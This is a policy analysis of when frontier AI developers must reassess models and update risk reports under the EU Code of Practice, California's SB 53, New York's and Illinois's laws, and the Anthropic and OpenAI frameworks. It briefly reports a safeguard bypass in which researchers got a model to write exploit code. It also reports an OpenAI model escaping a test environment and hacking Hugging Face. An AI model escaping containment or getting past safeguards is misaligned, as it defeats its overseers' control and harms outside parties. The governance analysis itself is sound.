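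In September the company considers letting the model use more computing power for each answer. A quick test shows 13 successes with twice the computing power and 27 with ten times as much. Because 13 is hardly different from 12, the company could argue that doubling the computing power does not materially undermine its justification. It could then offer the doubled version without a new report, but it would lose the exemption for unchanged models and have to send the AI Office a routine update by early November. The tenfold version exceeds the company's own limit, so it needs a full assessment before the company can offer it.

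| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 February 2027 | The model goes on the market, and the AI Office has the first Model Report. |
| 26 April | The company completes its assessment of the model with the tool. |
| 28 April | Its management approves the updated report. |
| 3 May | The tool becomes available to customers. |
| 5 May | The AI Office must have access to the updated report by this date. |
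| 3 September | The company runs the quick test with more computing power. |
| 1 October | A full assessment finds the risk of a general tenfold release unacceptable. |
| 18 October | After adding safeguards and reassessing the risk, management approves a second update for a restricted release. |
| 19 October | The tenfold version becomes available to 200 vetted security firms. |
| 25 October | The AI Office must have access to the second update by this date. |
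| 1 February 2028 | The company must have carried out its yearly framework assessment. |
| 25 April 2028 | The next routine update falls due if the company used its full five days in October and no exemption applies. |

The second update adds a test result and also changes the company's safety argument. In May the company argued that the model could not do much harm, but by October its argument depends on restricting who can use the strongest version. The company should therefore list new conditions under which this argument would fail, such as a vetted firm sharing its access with outsiders. If that happened, the company would have to update the report again even if the model had not changed.

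### Models no riskier than an accepted one

Appendix 2 sets the rules for the "similarly safe or safer" comparison, which a signatory makes separately for each risk. A reference model assessed under the Code must have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. These two requirements do not apply to a reference model from before the Code. For either kind of model, there must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

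The signatory must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison. The Code presumes this for the signatory's own models, and for another developer's model only if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading an open-weight model is therefore not always enough, because the developer may have withheld information about its training.

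The benchmarks for the comparison must be up to date but can be lightweight. They cover both general ability and the particular risk. Suppose the reference model scores 70 on a test of general reasoning and 24 on a set of hacking tasks. A newer model that scores 68 and 24 passes, while one that scores 60 and 35 fails for cyberattack risk, even though it is weaker overall. The company must also allow for measurement error and check for other differences, such as weaker safeguards.

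The developer of a model that passes must still update the report under Measure 7.6 if something materially undermines the justification. But the developer can skip several of the more demanding duties, including the outside evaluations and, if the model passes for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates. This makes sense for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, since repeating everything would take up skilled staff's time and reveal little.

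The minor increases that the comparison allows could add up. If model B is slightly stronger than A, and C is slightly stronger than B, a company might use each as the reference for the next. The Code makes this harder by requiring a newer reference model to complete the full assessment, but Appendix 2 does not expressly require every later model to be compared with the original. The AI Office could reasonably insist on that comparison when the chain of reference models is long.

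A reference model can also lose its status, for example because a new attack shows that its risks were never acceptable. The signatory then has six months to find a replacement or catch up, which is a long time if the attack works on both models. The rest of the Code still applies during those six months, so a signatory with reasonable grounds to believe that the newer model's justification has failed must update its report within a reasonable time.

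### When the risk is no longer acceptable

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, offering or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Before proceeding, it must also add safeguards or security measures and carry out another round of assessment.

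When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can change the terms of use, disable a tool or switch the model off without technical difficulty. It cannot recall open weights, so it should be more certain about the risk before it publishes them.

Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its framework, which leaves room for disagreement about when Measure 4.2 applies. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which might let a company go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. According to the CADE Project, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This limit is important because the least careful developer could otherwise set the standard for the others.

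Under Measure 4.2, a signatory must act without waiting for an order from a regulator. The Commission can take enforcement action, including recalls, from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic took a frontier model off the market for another legal reason, a US export control directive. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside and outside the country. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended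 both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to comply but disputed that such a narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

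A duty under US export control law therefore caused the suspension. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions the AI Act, the Code or SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm summary, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to frontier models. A user's nationality would not normally matter under the Code, because Measure 4.2 depends on whether the model's systemic risk is acceptable rather than on who may use it.

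Anthropic has signed the Code, so the bypass could also have raised the question of whether Measure 7.6 required an updated report. On Anthropic's account, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so the company probably did not need one. But Anthropic is defending its own product, and there is a serious argument that an update was required. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than almost all human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The case for selling Fable 5 widely therefore depends heavily on its safeguards, and would fail if a bypass opened up the full range of those abilities.

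Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding. Although a stricter filter like this is a deliberate change, it would not normally require a new Model Report before launch, because it strengthens the justification for releasing the model.

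### How much "materially" and "reasonable" leave open

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "confirmed" but not "materially" or "reasonable". The obvious objection is that this lets a company under commercial pressure decide privately that a change is too small to count. The company could also divide a large change into small ones. If it increases computing power per answer by 20% five times, each step may look minor, but the total is about two and a half times the original.

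Measure 7.6 offers a good answer to the second problem because it refers to the justification in the Model Report. The company should therefore compare the current model with the one described in that report, not with last month's version. If the report assumed the original amount of computing power, all five increases count together. The AI Office can check this using the report's assumptions and list of failure conditions.

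"Reasonable grounds" is also stricter than it sounds, because the company need not have concluded that its justification has failed. If its engineers have test results that would lead a competent person to doubt the justification, the company cannot avoid the duty by postponing a meeting to discuss them. It could still be difficult to show what the engineers knew, particularly if they never ran the relevant test.

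The drafters had convincing reasons to use "materially" rather than fixed numbers. One recital cites the rapid pace of AI development as a reason to interpret the Code by its purpose, and another calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. A rule requiring an update for every 10% rise in a benchmark score would apply to harmless improvements in translation and miss a new tool that made attacks much easier.

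Changing technology is a less convincing reason to leave the "reasonable amount of time" for finishing an update undefined. The same chapter sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents, and a maximum of, say, 60 days for updates would still work as technology changed. Without a maximum, a company could spend four months revising a report while the model remained on sale, then argue that the work was complicated. Measure 4.2 would require the company to act sooner if it judged the risk unacceptable, but it might not reach that judgement until it had finished the assessment.

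Better measures of severity would make "materially" easier to apply. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic intended these criteria for responding to bypasses and did not present them as an interpretation of the Code, but a signatory could use them to explain why one bypass undermines its justification and another does not. Anthropic was still drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and the criteria would need independent testing before a regulator relied on them.

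The AI Office can also clarify the Code's terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* provides for a review of the Code at least every two years and for guidance on its concepts. Guidance would settle what "materially" means more quickly than a revision, because signatories would have to sign any revised text again and may withdraw from the Code at any time.

### The yearly check of the framework

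A Model Report covers one model, or sometimes several closely related ones, while the framework contains the procedures for all of a company's models. Measure 1.3 sets a separate schedule for assessing the framework. A signatory must assess it every 12 months, counting from when it places its model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it has been or will be materially undermined.

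In the assessment, the company first considers whether its procedures suit the risks of its models, both now and as it expects to develop and sell them over the next year. It then examines whether it has followed those procedures. For example, if it promised a hacking test every three months and missed two, it must record the failures and the reasons. If the failures suggest that it may miss more tests, it must also plan how to prevent that.

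A Model Report may be poor because the company's framework is poor. If an outside researcher finds a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed, updating the report deals with that model, but the same tests may have missed the ability in the company's other models, so the company should also revise its testing procedure. It must make any necessary changes to the framework without undue delay, record them in a log, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of approving it internally.

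### Keeping the technical documentation current

Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, including those without systemic risk, to keep each model's technical documentation up to date. Some open-source models are exempt. For companies that follow the Code, the details are in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which includes an optional standard form.

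A signatory must update this documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including those in new versions of a model. This threshold is lower than the one for updating a Model Report, because the change does not have to undermine a safety argument. For example, a company that adds a new language to its model might have to update the documentation without reassessing any risks. The chapter does not specify how many days a signatory has to make the update.

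The information also goes to different recipients. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request, but the developer should give the companies theirs without being asked. The companies can also request further information that they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act. The developer must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. A travel agency whose assistant suddenly gains a tool that runs code could use this right to find out what the tool can do.

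The Safety and Security chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep additional records of the model's architecture, its tests and safeguards, and, as far as the provider knows, how it fits into larger systems. The AI Office can request these records, which are more detailed than the Model Report, even if the provider has just sent an updated report.

Signatories must keep old versions of the technical documentation until ten years after the model first went on the market. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. For a model sold from February 2027 to February 2030, the final text allows the company to delete the old versions in 2037 instead of 2040. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final chapter is generally more cautious and less prescriptive than the draft.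 The change matters most for models that stay on the market for a long time. A company may delete documentation written in the ninth year only a year later, when investigators could still need it to work out what the model could do.

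## When US state laws require a new assessment or disclosure

None of the three state laws contains a rule like Measure 7.6. Whether anyone has to test a released model again depends mostly on what the developer promised in its framework.

### The duties in section 22757.12

In section 22757.12 of SB 53, the California Legislature tied the duties to four events:

| Event | Duty | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
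| The developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Publish a transparency report beforehand or at the same time | Every frontier developer |
| A year passes | Review the framework and update it "as appropriate" | Large developers |
| The developer makes a material change to its framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Large developers |
| Three months pass, or another reasonable period | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers |

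A developer below the revenue threshold has to include only seven items in its transparency report: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items requires the developer to mention the model's dangers. A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

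A company can include all this in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count, and neither does use by the company's own staff. A limited preview for paying customers would normally count, because they receive the model to use it.

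Section 22757.12 never requires a new transparency report for a model that stays on the market unchanged. If a researcher showed in June that a model released in February could build working attacks, the Code would probably require a new assessment, but section 22757.12 would require nothing unless the developer's own framework did.

Even when a report is due, the company only has to summarise the assessments it made under its framework. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. But the company could conclude that an older assessment still covers the modified model, and summarise that one.

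### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", although it defines "deploy", "frontier model" and "property". Each large developer must instead describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so each developer sets its own test for when it must publish the report.

A court might not accept every company's definition of a substantial change. The Act states the duty to publish without referring to that definition, so a judge could find a change substantial whatever the company's framework said. The company would argue that the legislature left the question to developers, and the Act's wording gives that argument some support. However, the Act tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would count against a definition that hardly any change could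 meet.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish after a substantial modification, but they write no framework, so nobody has defined "substantial modification" for them. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

No California agency has express power to define "substantially modified". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That duty does not cover "substantially modified", so the courts or a new statute would have to clarify the term.

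### Five changes to one model

Much depends on the definition, as the earlier example of the flaw-explaining model can show. Suppose its developer is large, trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and has a framework that only repeats the statute's words.

| Change | Does it need a new transparency report? |
| --- | --- |
| A new version number for the same weights | No |
| A small safety patch | Probably not |
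| A tool that runs code | Open to dispute |
| Ten times more computing power for reasoning | Open to dispute |
| A cheaper, distilled model | Depends on how the developer makes it |

A company that trains another frontier model from scratch owes a report regardless of the version number, even if it calls the model version 5.1 and the model is weaker than version 5. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in the newsletter Model Republic, claims that users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the model's predecessor. Under SB 53, the predecessor's report would be enough only if the newer model was a version of the predecessor without substantial modification.

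A safety patch is usually a short round of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. It changes the weights, but few people would call the change substantial if the model otherwise behaves as before. A patch can have side effects that the company would have to test the model to find, and SB 53 doesn't require that test.

The tool and the longer reasoning are the hard cases because neither changes the weights. The Act's definition of a frontier model lists "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" together, so the company could argue that only a change to the network itself is a modification. The state could answer that the Act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include the tools the model runs with. The Act's wording probably favors the company, though its purpose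 probably favors the state. A risk disclosure ought to reveal changes like the one in the example, where a tenfold increase in computing power raised the model's score from 12 solved hacking exercises to 27.

Both changes required a full assessment before launch in the EU, but in California the same company could make both without publishing anything if its framework counted only changes to the weights as modifications and a court accepted that definition.

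Distillation means training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations on distillation. If the developer trains a new network from scratch, the small model is probably not a frontier model, because the Act counts computation for the training run and later modifications but doesn't mention computation used to produce the training examples. If the developer instead removes parts of the large model and trains the rest, the 3 × 10^26 operations originally spent on the large model count too, so the result is a frontier model, and probably a substantially modified one. Two products with the same abilities and price could therefore have different disclosure duties.

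### When a promise becomes enforceable

A large developer must write, publish and "comply with" its framework. If it promises in the framework to run a set of hacking exercises every three months and skips one, it has broken the law, even if the model is harmless. The same is true if it promises to repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool and fails to do so. In either case, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty.

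The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of at least three violations of California's AI safety law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it assesses each new model for four risks and assigns a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers. OpenAI had published evaluations under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which the watchdog says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices align with regulation.

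That reply does not settle whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them internal, the law would seem to require a summary of them in the transparency report. If it never assigned them, it would have to explain how it had complied with a framework that provides for them. However, the accusation comes from a campaigning organisation, and only the Attorney General can take it to court.

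In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently over long periods. Any company that words its promises loosely might be able to use this defence, and SB 53 doesn't direct courts to interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it.

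If a company copies a European duty from the Code into the framework it publishes for California, the state's Attorney General may be able to enforce that duty too. The contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes both the Code's "systemic risk acceptance determination" and SB 53's "critical safety incident". But SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and one of OpenAI's four categories, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart on California's list of catastrophic events. OpenAI could therefore argue that its promises about manipulation aren't enforceable there.

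### What happens if a company promises little

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company identifies substantial modifications, and the company could face a penalty for publishing a framework that doesn't. But the explanation can be short, and the test for a substantial modification can be undemanding. The framework must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but those are updates to the framework itself, and the word "any" suggests that there may be no such criteria. A company that promised a thorough assessment before each release and nothing afterwards would therefore seem to satisfy SB 53 without having to reassess a model that it leaves unchanged.

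A company can also withdraw a promise easily. If quarterly tests prove expensive, it can delete them from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's consent, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. It is unclear which version binds the company before it publishes the change. The published version is more likely, since outsiders have no other text to check the company's conduct against.

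The yearly review under SB 53 puts little pressure on a company. A large developer must only review its framework and update it where appropriate. It need not retest any model or publish its conclusions. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory must examine each year whether it has followed its framework.

### When a published report goes out of date

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

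Suppose a transparency report from February states that a model cannot combine several software flaws into a working attack, and in October the company's own tests show that it can. If the February statement was honest and reasonable when the company made it, the exception protects the company. Section 22757.12 does not expressly require a correction.

The company takes a much greater risk if it repeats the claim. If its sales staff send the February report to a bank in November as evidence that the model is safe, the company is making a new statement that it knows is wrong. The risk is less clear if the company only leaves the old report on its website, because readers will understand a dated report as a record of what the company believed in February. The Attorney General would have a fair case against an undated product page that makes the same claim, because readers will think it describes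 the model they can use today.

The ban therefore gives companies a reason to date and correct their claims. It has less effect on a company that never tests its model again, because that company can honestly deny knowing of any change. Even so, a court could find it unreasonable for the company to repeat a year-old claim about a model that had since gained several new tools.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

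Only one recurring duty in SB 53 concerns the risks of models themselves, and it covers their use inside the company. Developers use their own models to write software and run experiments, sometimes long before customers can use them. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing.

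The company must summarise the assessments it makes, but it does not have to make one every quarter. Its framework must describe how it assesses and manages internal risks, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company therefore again largely decides how often to assess these risks. The Act also does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a test inside the company counts. This matters because such tests can go wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

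The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers amended the bill to remove assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements and substitute confidential summaries. There is a good reason to keep them secret, since an account of how a model got past a company's controls could help someone else do the same. But secrecy also means that only a few officials could notice if a summary were missing or superficial.

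### What New York copies and adds

The final RAISE Act follows section 22757.12 closely. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats the seven basic items of the transparency report, the four summaries for large developers, the yearly review, the 30-day rule and the ban on false statements. It also leaves "substantially modified" to the developer's framework, as does Illinois. The main differences are:

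| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | As in California, from 2028 |
| Risk summaries in the transparency report | No set format | No set format | Machine-readable |
| Alternative to quarterly internal-use summaries | A reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state accepts | A reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, apparently with the state's agreement |
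| Disclosure statement | None | Renewal every two years, or sooner after certain changes | Renewal every year, or sooner after certain changes |
| Express power to consider further reporting duties | None | Yes | None |

New York's requirement for detail could affect how much a company must write about "substantially modified". One vague sentence on the term may be enough in California, but New York could object that it does not describe "in detail" how the company decides whether a model has been substantially modified. A company that publishes one framework for both states will have to meet New York's standard. California could then enforce the more detailed promises as well.

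The disclosure statement identifies the company and its owners, and has little to do with a model's safety. The company must renew the statement early if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. A privately held developer could need a new statement if a new investor took a 5% stake, but not if a tool doubled the model's skill at hacking.

New York's power to make rules is more useful. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement any part of the Act, so it could probably define "substantially modified", for example to include any change to a model's tools or computing power that materially improves its results in tests of dangerous capabilities. It may also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. A rule requiring new tests every six months would be easier to challenge, because the Act contains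 no such duty for the office to implement.

This power could remedy a lack of specificity that the final text shares with the bill it replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended Act is no more specific than California's about which modifications count, but New York now has an office that can clarify this.

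### How Illinois differs

Illinois has almost the same update duties. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the yearly review, the 30-day rule and the transparency report for substantially modified models. Machine-readable summaries will make it easier for researchers to compare a company's reports across versions, but they won't show changes the company considered too small to report.

The yearly audit required from 2028 could make more difference, because the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied with these duties. If a framework treats every new tool as a substantial modification and the company adds one without publishing a report, the auditor should notice. But the auditor checks compliance and cannot strengthen a weak definition of "substantial modification".

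Illinois also lets a developer comply with its whole Act by following a federal standard that meets the state's conditions, which include independent audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. Congress could also override the state laws altogether, as the White House was urging it to do in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

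### Whether disclosure is enough

California chose disclosure after a more ambitious bill on frontier models failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts to propose an approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up its principles as "trust but verify".

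Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They say lawmakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait too long. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later, and in the meantime the companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards.

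This is a reasonable defence of leaving "substantially modified" undefined at first. If the legislature had defined it in 2025 as, say, a 10% increase in training computation, the definition would have missed both the code-running tool and the longer reasoning. With published frameworks, the state can compare several definitions before choosing one, and outsiders can check a company's conduct against its promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI.

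The objection to this approach is that it gives companies an incentive to promise little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that it is "totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Letting companies choose the rules affects reassessment more than most subjects, because a company that leaves a test out of its framework also avoids producing evidence that the test was necessary.

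Disclosures are also less useful as evidence if each company decides for itself when to make them. In its findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". If one developer reports every new tool and another reports only new weights, a reader can't tell whether the second developer's silence means nothing important has changed.

A minimum definition of "substantial" change would address much of this without prescribing how companies test their models. The legislature could define a change in weights, tools or computing power as substantial whenever the developer has reason to think it materially increases catastrophic risk, and leave developers free to report more. This definition would not cover a model that becomes more dangerous because of discoveries made elsewhere. To cover such models, a state would need a duty that does not depend on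 deployment, such as a yearly reassessment of every frontier model that a large developer still offers.

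## Reassessment triggers in the developers' own frameworks

In the three states, whether anyone tests a released model again depends largely on what its developer has promised. Anthropic and OpenAI each split their promises between two documents, one written to satisfy the law and one voluntary.

Anthropic's voluntary document is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from 2023. When Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it said the RSP would continue to describe what it considers best practice, even where that differs from legal requirements. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices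 that go beyond the law.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework, so California probably couldn't penalise Anthropic for missing a deadline that appears only in the RSP. It could still act if Anthropic falsely claimed to have met the deadline, because the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the framework.

### What sets off a new assessment

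Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires reassessment mainly on a schedule. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, along with some that only Anthropic's staff can use. It must give test results and safeguards for each model, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The reports therefore keep covering an old model for as long as the public can use it, whereas the Code's six-monthly updates cover only a company's most capable models.

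Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when a model used inside the company is found to pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either of acting against Anthropic's intentions in a high-stakes setting or of automating research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

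Neither event is a discovery about a model already on sale. A Risk Report may also cover the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on 1 July covers the situation on 1 June, Anthropic could leave a weakness discovered on 2 June to the next report, which might not appear until 1 January. The company can act sooner, but the RSP sets no earlier deadline for a new analysis.

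OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties reassessment to two capability thresholds instead, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must test any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold if the existing safeguards report does not address that threshold's risks. Examples include significant new features, letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and a small update that unexpectedly makes it much more capable. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases.

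This list is better suited to changes after release than a rule that counts only new weights, because it could also cover additions such as a tool that runs code, which might qualify as a significant new feature. But the framework sets no interval for retesting a model that OpenAI has not changed. OpenAI also ordinarily expects no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned or distilled version of a model below the High level, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain.

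The Frontier Governance Framework combines events with a six-monthly check. The table compares all three documents.

| What might prompt a reassessment | Anthropic: RSP | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Risk Report every three to six months | Every six months, a decision on whether to update the reports on its most capable models | No interval |
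| Added computing power | No figure now; until 2026, four times the "effective compute" | No figure | No figure |
| Jump in capability | Release of a significantly more capable model | Material change, such as through further training | Any deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold |
| New tools or wider access | No separate trigger | Uses or integrations that materially increase risk | Significant new features, fine-tuning access or open weights |
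| Better elicitation | No separate trigger | No separate trigger | OpenAI reassesses its tests "as needed" |
| Outside findings | No separate trigger | Reason to believe that the risk profile may have materially changed | Evidence that safeguards are failing leads to a review of them |
| Incident | No separate trigger | A serious incident | Same as for outside findings |
| "Substantially modified" | No definition, since Anthropic handles SB 53 in its other document | No definition | The list of covered deployments is the nearest equivalent |

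OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does not define which changes lead to a new transparency report. This is a weakness, because SB 53 requires large developers to supply their own test. OpenAI could point to its grounds for updating its reports, or to the Preparedness Framework, since it presents the two frameworks as together describing its practices. A reader can piece together an answer from these, but it would be simpler, and safer for OpenAI, to state the test directly.

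### How OpenAI's promises differ from the Code

OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to summarise how it follows the Code, but the summary is looser than the Code on several points:

- The Code requires a routine update every six months unless an exemption applies. OpenAI promises to determine every six months whether to make one.
- The Code exempts a model only if its capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and it does not mention the other two.
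- The Code requires lighter tests at trigger points. OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run them, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has changed.

If OpenAI added a small tool that barely changed a model's test scores, the Code would normally require it to send the AI Office an update at the end of the six months, but under its own summary OpenAI could decide that no update was necessary.

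The difference may not matter in Europe, because OpenAI has committed to the Code itself and the unpublished framework behind the summary may be stricter. In California, however, the published document is the one that binds the company. Its promise to update a report when the report's justification fails applies only to models "subject to the EU AI Act". A model OpenAI sells in both places meets that condition, so the Attorney General could argue that the promise is enforceable in California too. OpenAI would probably reply that it was describing a European duty.

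### A calendar rule and a capability rule over one year

In a simplified example of both approaches, a company releases its flaw-explaining model on 1 January 2027, when the model solves 12 of 50 hacking exercises. The company repeats the full assessment every six months, and also whenever a quick test shows at least eight more successes than the last full assessment. It runs the quick test only when it updates the model.

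| Date in 2027 | What happens | Exercises solved | Which rule requires a full assessment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | Release | 12 | Already done |
| 1 March | Small update | 15 | Neither |
| 10 April | An outsider publishes a better scaffold | 24, but the company has not tested it | Neither |
| 1 July | Six months have passed | 24, using the new scaffold | The calendar rule |
| 15 September | The company trains the model further | 33 | The capability rule |

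The calendar rule triggers the first reassessment on 1 July, 82 days after the scaffold became public. The capability rule doesn't trigger one sooner because the company only looks for improvements it made itself. The capability rule works better in September, when the company discovers the jump from 24 to 33 before it offers the new version. The calendar rule alone would have allowed 108 days of use before the next assessment on 1 January 2028.

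Having both rules doesn't guarantee a good result. If the company used its old tools again in July, the model would solve about 15 exercises and the assessment would miss the scaffold. OpenAI acknowledges this problem by treating any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also promises to track new techniques and revise its tests when necessary. The principle is sensible, but without a date or a list of techniques, an outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise.

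The capability rule also has to compare each version with the last full assessment, because small gains could otherwise add up unnoticed. This could happen under the RSP between Risk Reports, because Anthropic can use one model's system card as the public analysis against which it judges the next model. The regular Risk Reports, which must cover every model still available to the public, reduce the problem.

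Anthropic also used to set a threshold for computing power. The October 2024 version of its framework required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training method, so a company that doubled both would reach the fourfold threshold. Such a threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. In the example, the scaffold raised the model's score from 15 to 24 but would not have increased effective compute.

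### Missed deadlines and new assessments

In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that in 2024 it finished a set of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval had ended. It had used the time to improve elicitation. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. The same review found that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

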